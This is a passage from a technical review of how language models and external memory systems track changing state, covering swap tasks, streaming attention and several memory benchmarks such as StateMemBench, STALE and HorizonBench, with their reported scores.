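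On the room-swap documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at every length, in line with the linear growth the theory calls for. Sonnet, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna solved none of them. With only five documents, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

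All seven models tested both ways at this length solved all five documents when they only had to list the swaps for an outside program. For Sonnet, this cut the median time from 136 seconds to 10, partly because it could process many sections of the document at once. The average cost per document fell from 33 cents to 15.

An outside program applies updates perfectly but can't correct one that the model misread. Two models with four billion parameters each solved three of the five longest documents this way. Between them they misread 3 of nearly 10,000 swaps, and each wrong answer came from a single misread pair of names.

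In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a large benefit from tools on a related task, finding a series of swaps that turns one arrangement into another. On the harder puzzles, twelve models solved 17 to 42% with reasoning text and 76 to 94% with access to a solver. Searching for the right swaps is harder than replaying a given list, and the solver was exact, so the gap is an upper limit on what a less reliable tool would add. The remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying errors as the models exchanged information with the solver.

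### When a parser can't read the updates

The case for testing without code is stronger when the updates are in ordinary prose. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also used 500 comments from public records of software projects, each accompanying a change to a field. A comment such as "moving this to the next release" mentions a change without naming the new value. A hand-written parser identified the recorded value in 4.6% of cases. A small model trained on similar comments did so in 68.8%, but guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects was correct in 61.0%. On 100 comments that stated the change explicitly, the trained model scored 92% and the parser 85%.

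Some of the vaguer comments probably don't contain enough information to recover the value, so 100% may not be achievable. The experiment supports the claim that code alone fails on such records, but it tested reading one change at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could track a long series of these changes internally.

Splitting the work between a model and a program can make answers worse. On 150 questions about the current state in long chat histories, GPT-6.1 Terra got 94.7% right when it read the history directly and 86.0% when an outside program kept the state. A program that stores only a fixed set of fields loses any information that doesn't fit into them.

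### What to report with a score

Researchers should report how many tokens a model could write, how much reasoning effort the provider's settings allowed, whether the model could run code, and whether the instructions discouraged it from doing so. Testing the same streams with and without tools is even better, because it distinguishes a failure to read the updates from a failure to apply them.

Evaluations should report the share of answers cut off by the output limit alongside the score. Without that share, Opus's 17 out of 30 looks like poor tracking. Accuracy among finished answers is also useful, but it can overstate a model's ability because the streams the model finishes may be the easier ones. Opus finished only 6 of its 30 general finite problems and got 3 of those right, but 6 is too few to tell how well it would have done with a higher output limit.

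## Memory systems when the history is no longer in view

In nearly all the tests so far, the updates were still in the context window when the model was questioned, so it could reconstruct the answer from them. An assistant that works with the same person for months may not be able to do this. According to *Context as an Environment* (2026), the longest conversation histories in the BEAM benchmark run to ten million tokens, too many for current models to read at once. LongMemEval, another test of conversational memory, has a version with about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

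A *memory system* is software that saves information from each piece of text as it arrives and later puts some of that information into the model's context window. It usually has to select what to save before anyone has asked a question. In the shelf stream, a system that stored only the latest counts, 52 and 18, and discarded all seven updates could still report the present stock and apply the next delivery, but it could not report what shelf A held before the recount.

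### Fluent output without recall

The simplest way to run a model on an endless stream is to drop the oldest tokens and attend only to the most recent ones. The output then tends to collapse, because transformers learn to direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. The StreamingLLM method prevents the collapse by keeping the first few tokens along with the recent ones. It preserves nothing from the text in between, because the first tokens can't encode anything that comes after them, as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*.

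Cao and colleagues propose measuring three distances separately. The *stability horizon* is how long a model can run before its predictions deteriorate by more than a set amount. The *access horizon* is how far back a change in the text can still alter the output. The *utility horizon* is the longest delay at which the model still does a task well enough:

H = sup{d : S(d) ≥ α},

where S(d) is the score when the deciding information comes d tokens before the question, and α is the lowest acceptable score.

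A short proof shows that the first distance can be infinite while the others are finite. If each token in a stream depends only on the W tokens before it, a model with access to only the latest W tokens can predict the stream equally well forever. But if the model is asked to recall a random symbol placed just outside that window, it can do no better than chance, because nothing in the window depends on the symbol.

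Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment with a 2,048-token window and 128,000-token streams. Each recall question had four possible answers and came 16,384 tokens after the relevant fact. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, relative to its value after 2,000 tokens.

| Method | Relative perplexity at 128,000 tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 5.40 | 25% |
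| StreamingLLM | 1.04 | 25% |
| Recurrent memory | 1.08 | 46% |
| StreamingLLM with search | 1.05 | 78% |
| Attention to the whole stream | 1.00 | 96% |

StreamingLLM predicted text almost as well at the end as at the start, but its recall was no better than chance. Keeping eight initial tokens instead of four made no difference to recall, and doubling the window helped only with facts that the larger window still covered. Cao and colleagues don't name the model they tested, so the figures for recurrent memory and search may not carry over to other models, whereas the result for StreamingLLM follows from its design.

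They add that a fair test must hide the question from the system while it writes its memory. A system that knows the question can save just the sentence that answers it, so the test measures ordinary search instead of memory.

### What each design keeps and loses

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every update, in order | Nothing until the window is full, but the model must do all the tracking |
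| Search over stored text | Every passage, though the model sees only a few | Updates that don't resemble the question, and often their order |
| Rewritten summary | Whatever the model chose to write down | Anything it left out of one version |
| Structured records | A current value for each field | Details that fit no field, and often past values |
| Recurrent memory | A compressed trace of everything | Exact details, as new text interferes with old |

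*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) compares most of these designs on one task. A log records when services are granted access to databases, lose it and sometimes regain it, and the model must determine whether a given service may now write to a given database. Some grants expire, and decisions from higher-ranking sources override those from lower-ranking ones. The logs come in pairs that have opposite correct answers but differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them. The table gives accuracy after 256 events for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, though not every model was tested with every design.

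| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full log, immediate answer | 48–55% |
| Full log, with reasoning text | 64–73% |
| Search by relevance to the question | 68% at most |
| Ledger that the model rewrites every 16 events | About 50% |
| Model reads each event, then applies the updates itself | 58–59% |
| Model reads each event, and a program applies the updates | 80–89% |

The model tended to drop ledger entries it judged inactive, and a dropped entry never came back. The final ledgers mentioned the service and database in question in only 8 of 80 streams. They used an average of 171 of the 256 tokens available, so lack of space wasn't the cause. The same model read 35,743 of 35,744 events correctly when it saw them one at a time. As in the StateBench experiments with an outside program, the models read updates well but applied long series of them badly.

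Search has a limit that no choice of model can remove. Suppose that m events alternately grant and withdraw the same permission, beginning and ending with a grant, and that the memory keeps b of them without regard to their order. Searching by similarity of wording does this if the search ignores time stamps. If we exchange the last two events, the correct answer flips. The memory's best strategy is to keep only withdrawals, of which there are (m − 1)/2. It then has the last withdrawal, whose position settles the answer, with probability 2b/(m − 1). Otherwise the model must guess, so its error rate is at least

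½ × (1 − 2b/(m − 1)) = ½ − b/(m − 1).

The figure is 40% with 101 events and 10 saved lines. A memory that kept only the latest effective event for each part of the state would make no such errors.

A more selective search can avoid the limit. Guo and Guo built a search that kept the whole log and, after receiving the question, picked out the lines the answer depended on. It did as well as the program at 256 events, so choosing lines by their effect on the state mattered more than compressing the log.

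Stronger models can rely on the full log for longer. After 256 events, gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model from the MD5 experiment, was right 95% of the time from the log, about four points below its score when given the current state. After 1,024 events, it scored 87% from the log and 99% from the state, which used about a twentieth as many tokens as the log. The best models of late 2026 may not need stored state until the log is much longer. In the chat-history test described earlier, GPT-6.1 Terra did better when it read the history directly than when a program kept the records.

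Guo and Guo also knew the access rules in advance and could write them into the program, an advantage that ordinary conversations don't offer. When they asked a 32-billion-parameter code model to write the update rule, it succeeded on a simpler second task but failed on this one, where it had to handle the ranking of sources.

Recurrent memory does not require choosing fields or passages, but it has not yet shown a large benefit on tests like these. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) added a fixed-size recurrent memory to a four-billion-parameter transformer and trained it to answer questions after the relevant text had left the window. On LongMemEval questions whose evidence was entirely outside the window, the modified model scored more than ten percentage points higher than the original.

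Much of that lead probably comes from the extra training, not from what the memory stored. The best version of LiveMem scored 30.2% on LongMemEval with the whole history, and 29.4% when Liu and colleagues cut off the old text so that the memory never received it. Including the old text helped more on some other tests, by up to 4.2 points. Ordinary search scored 54.8% on LongMemEval, and a text memory that the model kept rewriting scored 38.6%.

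### How StateMemBench sets its traps

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, which distinguishes between a system losing a new value and ignoring it in favour of the old one. A low score on a memory test doesn't by itself show which happened. The benchmark contains 234 simulated conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance.

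Each conversation begins as an *event program*, a list of operations that declare rules, change values, make exceptions and retract decisions. A simulator replays the whole list to find the correct answer. Fan and colleagues also run several simple wrong strategies on the same list, such as using the last value mentioned, using the most frequent one, or repeating a stated total without recomputing it. A program makes a useful test when at least one of these strategies gives a different answer from the full replay. A language model then turns the program into dialogue, and software checks that every necessary fact appears in the right session.

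In one shopping example, a customer orders 10 snack packs a week and says that two weeks will take 20. Later, the customer cuts the weekly order to 7. When the customer then asks how many packs to order for a two-week trip, the correct answer is 14, but a system that repeats the old total gives 20.

A finance example starts with a rule for a quarterly bonus. A bonus under $1,900 stays in the current account, and one over $6,200 goes into a retirement account. The user receives $7,017 and announces the retirement contribution with some enthusiasm. Later, the user mentions in passing a bonus of only $1,517. The test question asks whether this bonus will go into the retirement account "like last time", which suggests the old answer.

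| Type of question | Wrong strategy it catches | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Keeping an earlier commitment after a value has changed | 116 |
| Sequence | Repeating a total after one of its inputs has changed | 72 |
| Salience | Preferring the value that people mention most | 51 |
| Compound | A mixture of these | 44 |
| Control | Giving up a value that is still correct | 39 |

Without the controls, a system could do well by always preferring the newest value. In a control, someone later mentions a different value but lacks the authority to change the decision.

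Of the 234 conversations, 190 are short, each with 18 sessions, about 3,000 tokens and one question. The other 44 each combine three separate traps and have about 38 sessions, 7,000 to 15,000 tokens and three questions, which brings the total to 322 questions. The system answers in its own words. A judge model then matches the answer to the correct value, the trap value or another plausible value, or records that it matches none of them.

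### What the memory systems scored

Fan and colleagues ran each memory system with two models, Qwen-3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both with reasoning switched off. The table shows the DeepSeek results, with the four types of trap combined in the third column and the controls in the last.

| System | All questions | Traps | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 14.9% | 8% | 64% |
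| Keyword search (BM25) | 14.3% | 4% | 87% |
| Search by meaning | 20.5% | 10% | 100% |
| GraphRAG, search over a graph of entities | 17.4% | 10% | 69% |
| Mem0, which extracts and edits facts | 17.7% | 7% | 95% |
| A-Mem, which links notes together | 19.9% | 10% | 95% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 29% | 87% |

The controls make up 12% of the questions, so a system that always kept the old value would score about 12% overall. Most of the systems did only slightly better. Nearly two-thirds of Mem0's correct answers came from the controls.

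DeepSeek still gave stale answers with the full history in context, choosing the trap value 64% of the time. GPT-5.4 Nano had the best long-context score, 27.7%, largely because it did well on salience questions. Two further memory systems, LightMem and MemoryOS, scored below 3%, but Fan and colleagues suspect they may not have been set up properly and leave them out of their conclusions.

All these scores are low partly because of how Fan and colleagues chose the conversations. They kept a trap only if Claude Haiku 4.5 usually fell for it when given the whole transcript, and if a stronger model found the correct answer at least two times out of three when given only the relevant sessions. The questions are therefore answerable, but they were selected because they mislead a weaker model. The scores don't measure how often a model gives stale answers in ordinary conversations, and Fan and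 colleagues didn't test frontier models.

StateMem, the paper's own system, makes one model call per conversation turn. It saves facts as separate records, marks old records as superseded, and notes which records depend on others. When a record changes, a simple program flags everything that depends on it. When a question is asked, the model sees only the active records, with an instruction to recompute any flagged value. StateMem makes about 165 to 600 calls per conversation, far more than reading the transcript once would take.

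Marking old records as superseded helped most. With DeepSeek, extracting facts alone scored 17.4%, adding these marks raised the score to 29.8%, and the complete system reached 36.3%. Removing the step that flags dependent records left the score slightly higher, at 37.3%. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports the opposite for StateGraph, another system of linked records. Without the step that passes changes along the links, its score for revising the right records fell from 79.5 to 45.6. How much tracking dependencies helps may therefore depend on how many links lie between a change and its consequences.

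StateMem's lead was smaller with the weaker model, Qwen, where it scored 23.3% and GraphRAG scored 22.4%, too close to separate. Since StateMem counters the mistakes that the benchmark is designed to provoke, Fan and colleagues treat its margin as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which they didn't design, StateMem scored 65.6% with DeepSeek, compared with 59.4% for Mem0 and 66.6% for the full history.

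Fan and colleagues then reduced their method to a prompt containing the numbered transcript and whatever the memory system retrieved. The model first writes up to 250 words tracing how each relevant value changed. It then answers by four rules: later values replace earlier ones, standing rules take precedence over past examples, totals must be recomputed, and a fact holds until it is replaced or expires. In a *cost-matched control*, the model receives the same text and word limit but is asked only to summarize the relevant information. The table gives the percentage correct on 60 StateMemBench questions.

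| Memory system | Qwen: alone | Control | State prompt | DeepSeek: alone | Control | State prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 71.7 |
| A-Mem | 23.3 | 35.0 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 |
| Keyword search | 20.0 | 31.7 | 56.7 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 |
| LightMem | 3.3 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 1.7 | 51.7 | 68.3 |

Across six memory systems, the state prompt raised scores by 32 to 67 points. Judging by the comparison with the control, 15 to 32 of those points came from the tracing and the rules. The rest came from the transcript and the summary step, which the systems didn't have when they worked alone. LightMem was nearly useless alone but did as well as the others with the prompt, which suggests that the model was working mainly from the transcript.

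The 60 questions include proportionally more controls than the full benchmark, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier table. On the same questions, StateMem scored 28.3% with Qwen, half the prompt's score. When a conversation fits in the context window, tracing the changes after seeing the question can work much better than storing a state in advance. All the StateMemBench conversations fit, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the original text is gone.

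The prompt also helped less outside StateMemBench. On LongMemEval with DeepSeek, its scores ranged from five points below the control to five points above it.

### Stale answers with all the evidence supplied

To rule out search failures, Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the LongMemEval sessions that contained the evidence for each question. The model still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two judge models from different developers agreed that 16 of the 36 errors (44%) came from acting on a stale or incomplete version of the state. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 60%. The 16 errors are about 5% of all questions.

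The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.37 between the two models. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for two runs of the same judge, but they also report 77.8% raw agreement, and kappa for a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.58 at that level of agreement. Two human annotators labelled fewer errors as stale or incomplete than the judges did, on a small sample chosen to include disputed cases.

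"Stale" also describes only some of the 16 errors. Ten came from questions that combined several sessions, and only two from questions about a fact that had changed. In one example, a user mentions a small fish tank set up for a friend's child, and later talks at length about two other tanks. When asked for the total including the child's tank, the model answers two instead of three. Nothing had replaced the first tank, so the model left out a fact that was still true. The experiment shows that a model can get the state wrong even when it is given all the evidence, but it provides little information about superseded values in particular.

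### Asking the same questions as facts arrive

In one part of MINTEval, Lee and colleagues paused simulated stories about people and objects after every five facts, recalculated the correct answers, and asked every question that could be answered from the facts so far.

| Facts so far | 10 or fewer | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–50 | 51–80 | 81 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 98% | 83% | 83% | 79% | 64% | 44% |
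| Search | 70% | 59% | 54% | 43% | 36% | 26% |
| Mem-α, a trained memory system | 95% | 72% | 69% | 64% | 48% | 41% |
| MemAgent, which rewrites a text memory | 84% | 74% | 71% | 65% | 53% | 51% |

These stories contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the size of the context window can't explain the decline. The mix of questions also changes as a story goes on, because more of them become answerable, and this may explain part of the decline. Accuracy fell most on questions about the past, such as where Daniel was sixteen moves ago, dropping from 94% to 9% with full context.

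Questions asked immediately after a change test updating more directly. Accuracy on them fell from 95.7% to 87.0% when the model could read the full text. It fell much more for the systems that kept only part of the text, from 80.4% to 60.7% with Mem-α and from 62.0% to 30.3% with search.

The full benchmark also includes long chats, Wikipedia revisions and code changes, with an average of 138,800 tokens per history. Seven systems averaged 27.9%. MemAgent scored highest, at 33.4%, but it writes a new memory for each question, so it would fail Cao and colleagues' condition that the question stay hidden. Full context scored only 21.0% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose 65,000-token limit excluded most of the longer histories. When Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, full context outperformed every memory system.

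Lee and colleagues checked what four of the systems had supplied to the model for questions about Wikipedia revisions. The systems supplied the necessary evidence only 58.3% of the time. Errors in using that evidence lowered the score by another 25.2 points.

The way these systems stored updates partly explains what went missing. Mem-α and AtomMem, another trained system, mostly added new entries instead of revising old ones, so old and new values piled up together. Additions made up 66% and 88% of their operations, respectively. SimpleMem instead condensed about 184,000 characters of revisions into 5 to 10 entries and tried to remove duplicates. Because successive revisions of an article are nearly identical, the small edits needed to answer the questions were easy to lose.

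### When the answer depends on many lines

Summaries and search work best when a few lines are enough to answer the question. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on logs where an answer may depend on many lines. In each log, an agent tries to identify a hidden item from a list, such as a Pokémon with certain attributes. In each round it calls a search tool and makes a guess, and the simulated environment returns feedback on what the guess got right and wrong. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and the questions are about the tool results, the feedback or the identity of the item.

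Fang and colleagues gave the same Qwen model four kinds of external memory: standard search, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. At most lengths, none did better than the model's own context window, although MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues suggest that the memory systems misread structured tool output and discarded clues. Losing even one clue in this puzzle may leave several possible items.

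They also estimated how much of a log a model must go through to answer each kind of question. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128,000 tokens.

| Tool output | Question is about | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

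Accuracy fell as the amount of necessary text rose, even though the logs were equally long. However, the four groups contain different tasks, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

AgentLongBench tests a narrower kind of state tracking than StateMemBench. The agent's knowledge changes as it rules out possibilities, but the hidden item stays the same. Later clues never cancel earlier ones, so a system could find the item by collecting the clues in any order.

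*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines scattered evidence with facts that change. One question is how many of Vera's business trips go outside her home country. The records give her home city, the country of each city and the hotel for each trip, and a later record changes one booking to a city in her own country. The full version of the question depends on 44 records, and the word "abroad" appears only in irrelevant records.

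The same model scored 30 to 48% with four memory systems, 58% with keyword search, and 80% with the whole history. It scored 96% when given only the relevant records, so it rarely failed at combining them. In most failures, the memory system could supply a missing intermediate fact when queried for it directly, but didn't retrieve it for the larger question. Answering the smaller questions first and building the final answer from them raised scores by up to 30 points.

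Good scores for recalling stated facts didn't predict good scores on MemDerive. Mem0 beat keyword search on LongMemEval, 84.0% to 78.6%, but every memory system did worse than keyword search on MemDerive.

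## Updates that are implied rather than stated

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that she loves long evening runs. In March she mentions that she has broken her ankle and asks how to climb stairs on crutches. If she asks in April for ideas for a free evening, the assistant shouldn't suggest a ten-kilometre run, even though she never said she couldn't run.

Each line of the shelf stream names its operation, but here the assistant must notice that an accident affects the user's evening plans, then decide what it changes and for how long. The user can't run in April, but she probably still likes running and may start again by autumn. StateMemBench also tests whether a system works out the consequences of a change, but its conversations state the rules that link the two.

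Some older memory tests don't seem to require models to infer unstated updates. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examined 80 statements from two of these tests, LongMemEval and LoCoMo. The statements used verb forms that can mark a situation as temporary, but no question depended on noticing this. Whenever a fact changed, either a later message stated the change or the latest mention of the fact contained the answer.

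### How STALE hides a conflict

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested 400 *implicit conflicts*, in which a new message makes an old belief about the user untenable but nobody corrects that belief. If an old message supports the value v_o(a) for some attribute a, the new message m_n must satisfy

m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a),

which means that m_n, together with common knowledge K, implies that the old value no longer holds. No later message may say so explicitly.

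In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user breaks a leg and can no longer cycle to work.

One language model uses a list of 104 attributes, such as bedtime or commute, to write an initial statement. Another writes a newer statement that should conflict with the first without mentioning it. A checking step rejects pairs that are implausible, don't conflict, or state the conflict too openly. Role-playing models then expand each statement into a short conversation. These two conversations and 48 unrelated ones form a history of about 150,000 tokens.

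Chao and colleagues ask about each conflict in three ways. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request for a maintenance plan that assumes the user still rides every day. The third is an open request for a week's commuting plan that doesn't mention the bike or the leg. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

| System | Same attribute: direct | False premise | Open request | Knock-on: direct | False premise | Open request | Overall |
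|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but when a question assumed the outdated fact, it resisted the false premise only 30% of the time, although the history was identical. A model may be able to work out that a fact is out of date and still not check it when the user takes it for granted.

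The direct question is also easier because it hints that something may have changed. Any answer that recognises the old fact may no longer hold is marked correct. Since all 400 scenarios contain a real conflict, a system that called every fact possibly outdated would get full marks on this question. STALE therefore can't show how often a system discards facts that are still true.

LightMem, one of the memory systems in the table, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those wrongly. When it stored new evidence, it found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

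When new information arrives, CUPMem, the paper's own system, compares it with stored facts, including facts about other areas of the user's life that it might affect. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, with large gains on both the direct questions and the false premises. On open requests, it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro did by reading the history. According to *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, CUPMem uses 90,600 tokens and takes nearly six minutes per knock-on case, compared with 12,500 tokens and a minute and a half for StateGraph.

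*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) found one reason why failures on open requests are hard to fix. A checker that looks for outdated claims in a draft answer often catches errors when the question mentions the old state, but it misses most of them when the request is open. An assistant that plans a riverside run for the user with the broken ankle never claims that her ankle is fine, so the checker has no false sentence to find.

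In *TRACE* (2026), a memory-management method using a Gemini model later scored about 91% on 128 of STALE's 200 knock-on scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on all 200. But a comparison method in the same experiments scored about 74% on those 128, so much of the gain probably came from the model or the test setup.

### Preferences generated from a graph

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simulated user's preferences and generates conversations from them. A graph links related preferences, such as diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five connected preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event without giving the new values, though later conversations may reveal them. The generator records every change and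 its cause.

In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose which of five replies, written in different styles, she would now prefer.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, each with a six-month history of about 163,000 tokens on average. Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five models all got wrong without the history. Keeping questions that at least three of the five got wrong raised average accuracy by 11.9 points.

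### Failing to find or failing to update

HorizonBench separates failures to retrieve a preference from failures to update it in two ways. About 41% of the questions concern preferences that never changed, so a model only has to find them. When a preference did change, its original value is normally one of the four wrong options. A model that chooses it has probably found the old preference and failed to revise it. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, models would choose the original value in a quarter of them.

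The models averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the original value 29.2% of the time. All 25 models showed both effects, but both are small, and how often the models chose the original value depends heavily on which model generated the questions.

| Generator | Questions | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged | Errors choosing the original value |
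|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

The o3 questions were the only ones on which models chose the original value in more than a third of their errors. On the other three-quarters of the benchmark, they chose it about as often as any other wrong option. They also did almost as badly when nothing had changed, so a failure to update can't explain most of the errors in the main test.

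A smaller experiment gives better evidence. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. This left a median of 5,300 tokens. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations | Relevant conversations, change stated |
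|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting out the irrelevant text didn't help, so the models' main problem was not searching a long history. Both models did better when the user stated the change. When it was only implied, GPT-6 Astra chose the original value in 76 of its 146 errors and Gemini 4 Argon in 47 of its 84. Both shares are far above a quarter, although the shortened text always contained the original value and may not have mentioned the other wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions after the user had stated her new preference, so inferring the change wasn't its only difficulty.

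Search tools did particularly badly on the life events. Keyword search retrieved the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have retrieved it for 22.1%. A request for advice shares few words with an earlier message about a promotion.

### How often events change people's preferences

Li and colleagues based the 15% figure on a study of 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same preferences again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

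This estimate doesn't subtract the changes people would have reported anyway, and 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training. The study measures how often preferences change after an event, but not which new preference the event leads to.

If more than 80% of events leave preferences largely unchanged, an assistant that assumes a user's preferences are the same after a promotion will usually be right, which complicates the idea of a correct answer. HorizonBench also includes unchanged preferences, but 59% of its questions are about preferences that did change.

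### Where everyone is in a novel

Novels also leave many changes of state for the reader to infer. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 English-language novels, ten in each of four length ranges. The models had to summarize each chapter in one sentence, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time had passed in the story. The questions covered the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the chapters, to test whether the models knew the state of the story at different points.

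There was no human answer key. Hamilton and colleagues had each model read the chapters one at a time, combined its answers, and measured how closely its answer for the whole novel matched the combined answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores on complete novels. The last column is the score for randomly paired answers.

| Task | Under 32K tokens | 32K–64K | 64K–128K | Over 128K | Random pairs |
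|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Elapsed time | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that no model kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's summaries didn't get worse, but its answers about locations did. Other models declined more sharply, with DeepSeek V3's summary score falling from 0.69 to 0.30 in the longest novels. The time estimates are weak evidence of tracking, since models did equally well when they received only the title and author.

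Location scores were low even for short novels, where memory should matter least. Since the reference answers came from the same model, a low score could mean that the model lost track over the whole book, made mistakes chapter by chapter, or described the same place in different words. If the model made the same mistake in both the reference answer and the tested answer, it would still get full credit.

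All seven models date from the first half of 2025. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR score reflects how much retrieval has improved since then, but the model's HorizonBench results show that it can still miss what a passage implies.

### More than one reasonable reading

Implied updates are closer to ordinary conversation than cup swaps are, but they can be ambiguous. An answer marked wrong may reflect a different but reasonable reading of the event, whereas a series of swaps has only one correct answer.

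*HabitusMem* (2026) gives a clear example. A user says she has really got into jasmine tea, and later says she bought some as a birthday present for her sister. She then asks what to pick up for herself. The answer key marks jasmine tea as wrong because the last purchase was a gift. Of the two models tested, one gave the expected answer in none of its ten trials and the other in one. But the user had said she liked the tea herself, and *HabitusMem* acknowledges that its key is stricter than the history supports.

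Chao and colleagues took more care to exclude other readings. They filtered the surrounding conversations so that none could add another clue about the changed fact, and adjusted the date of each question so that the new state should still apply. At least one member of the team reviewed every scenario and rejected conflicts that relied on a loose association. They report 95.8% agreement between human and automatic marking, but this measures only whether answers were marked correctly and doesn't show whether independent readers would have inferred the same change.

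Some of the inferences are debatable. In one knock-on example, a user who had settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. According to the answer key, the user has moved away, but someone on a long desert holiday could write the same thing. Answering "possibly" is enough to pass the direct question, but answers to the open request fail if they are too vague. Human markers accepted seven open answers that the automatic judge had rejected, and rejected none that it had accepted.

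HorizonBench has the most direct check of its answer key. For 60 questions, three annotators saw the old preference, the user's messages about the event and the five possible values, and chose the value that now described the user. The majority agreed with the key on 86.7% of the questions, and all three agreed with it on 70%. This shows that people can usually infer the new value, but because the annotators knew which preference to consider, it doesn't test whether people would notice the change unprompted.

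The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the key, so ambiguity can't explain most of their errors. It may explain more of Gemini 4 Argon's errors, since that model scored 76.2% on those questions and 63.5% on the sample of 200, but 42 questions are too few to be sure.

The passage of time can be an implied update too. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether models stop using short-term preferences that have expired. Agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 65%, and relied on the outdated preference 37 to 40% of the time. According to the paper, a burst of interest may be a passing curiosity or the start of a lasting interest, and even a careful reader may not be able to tell which at the time.

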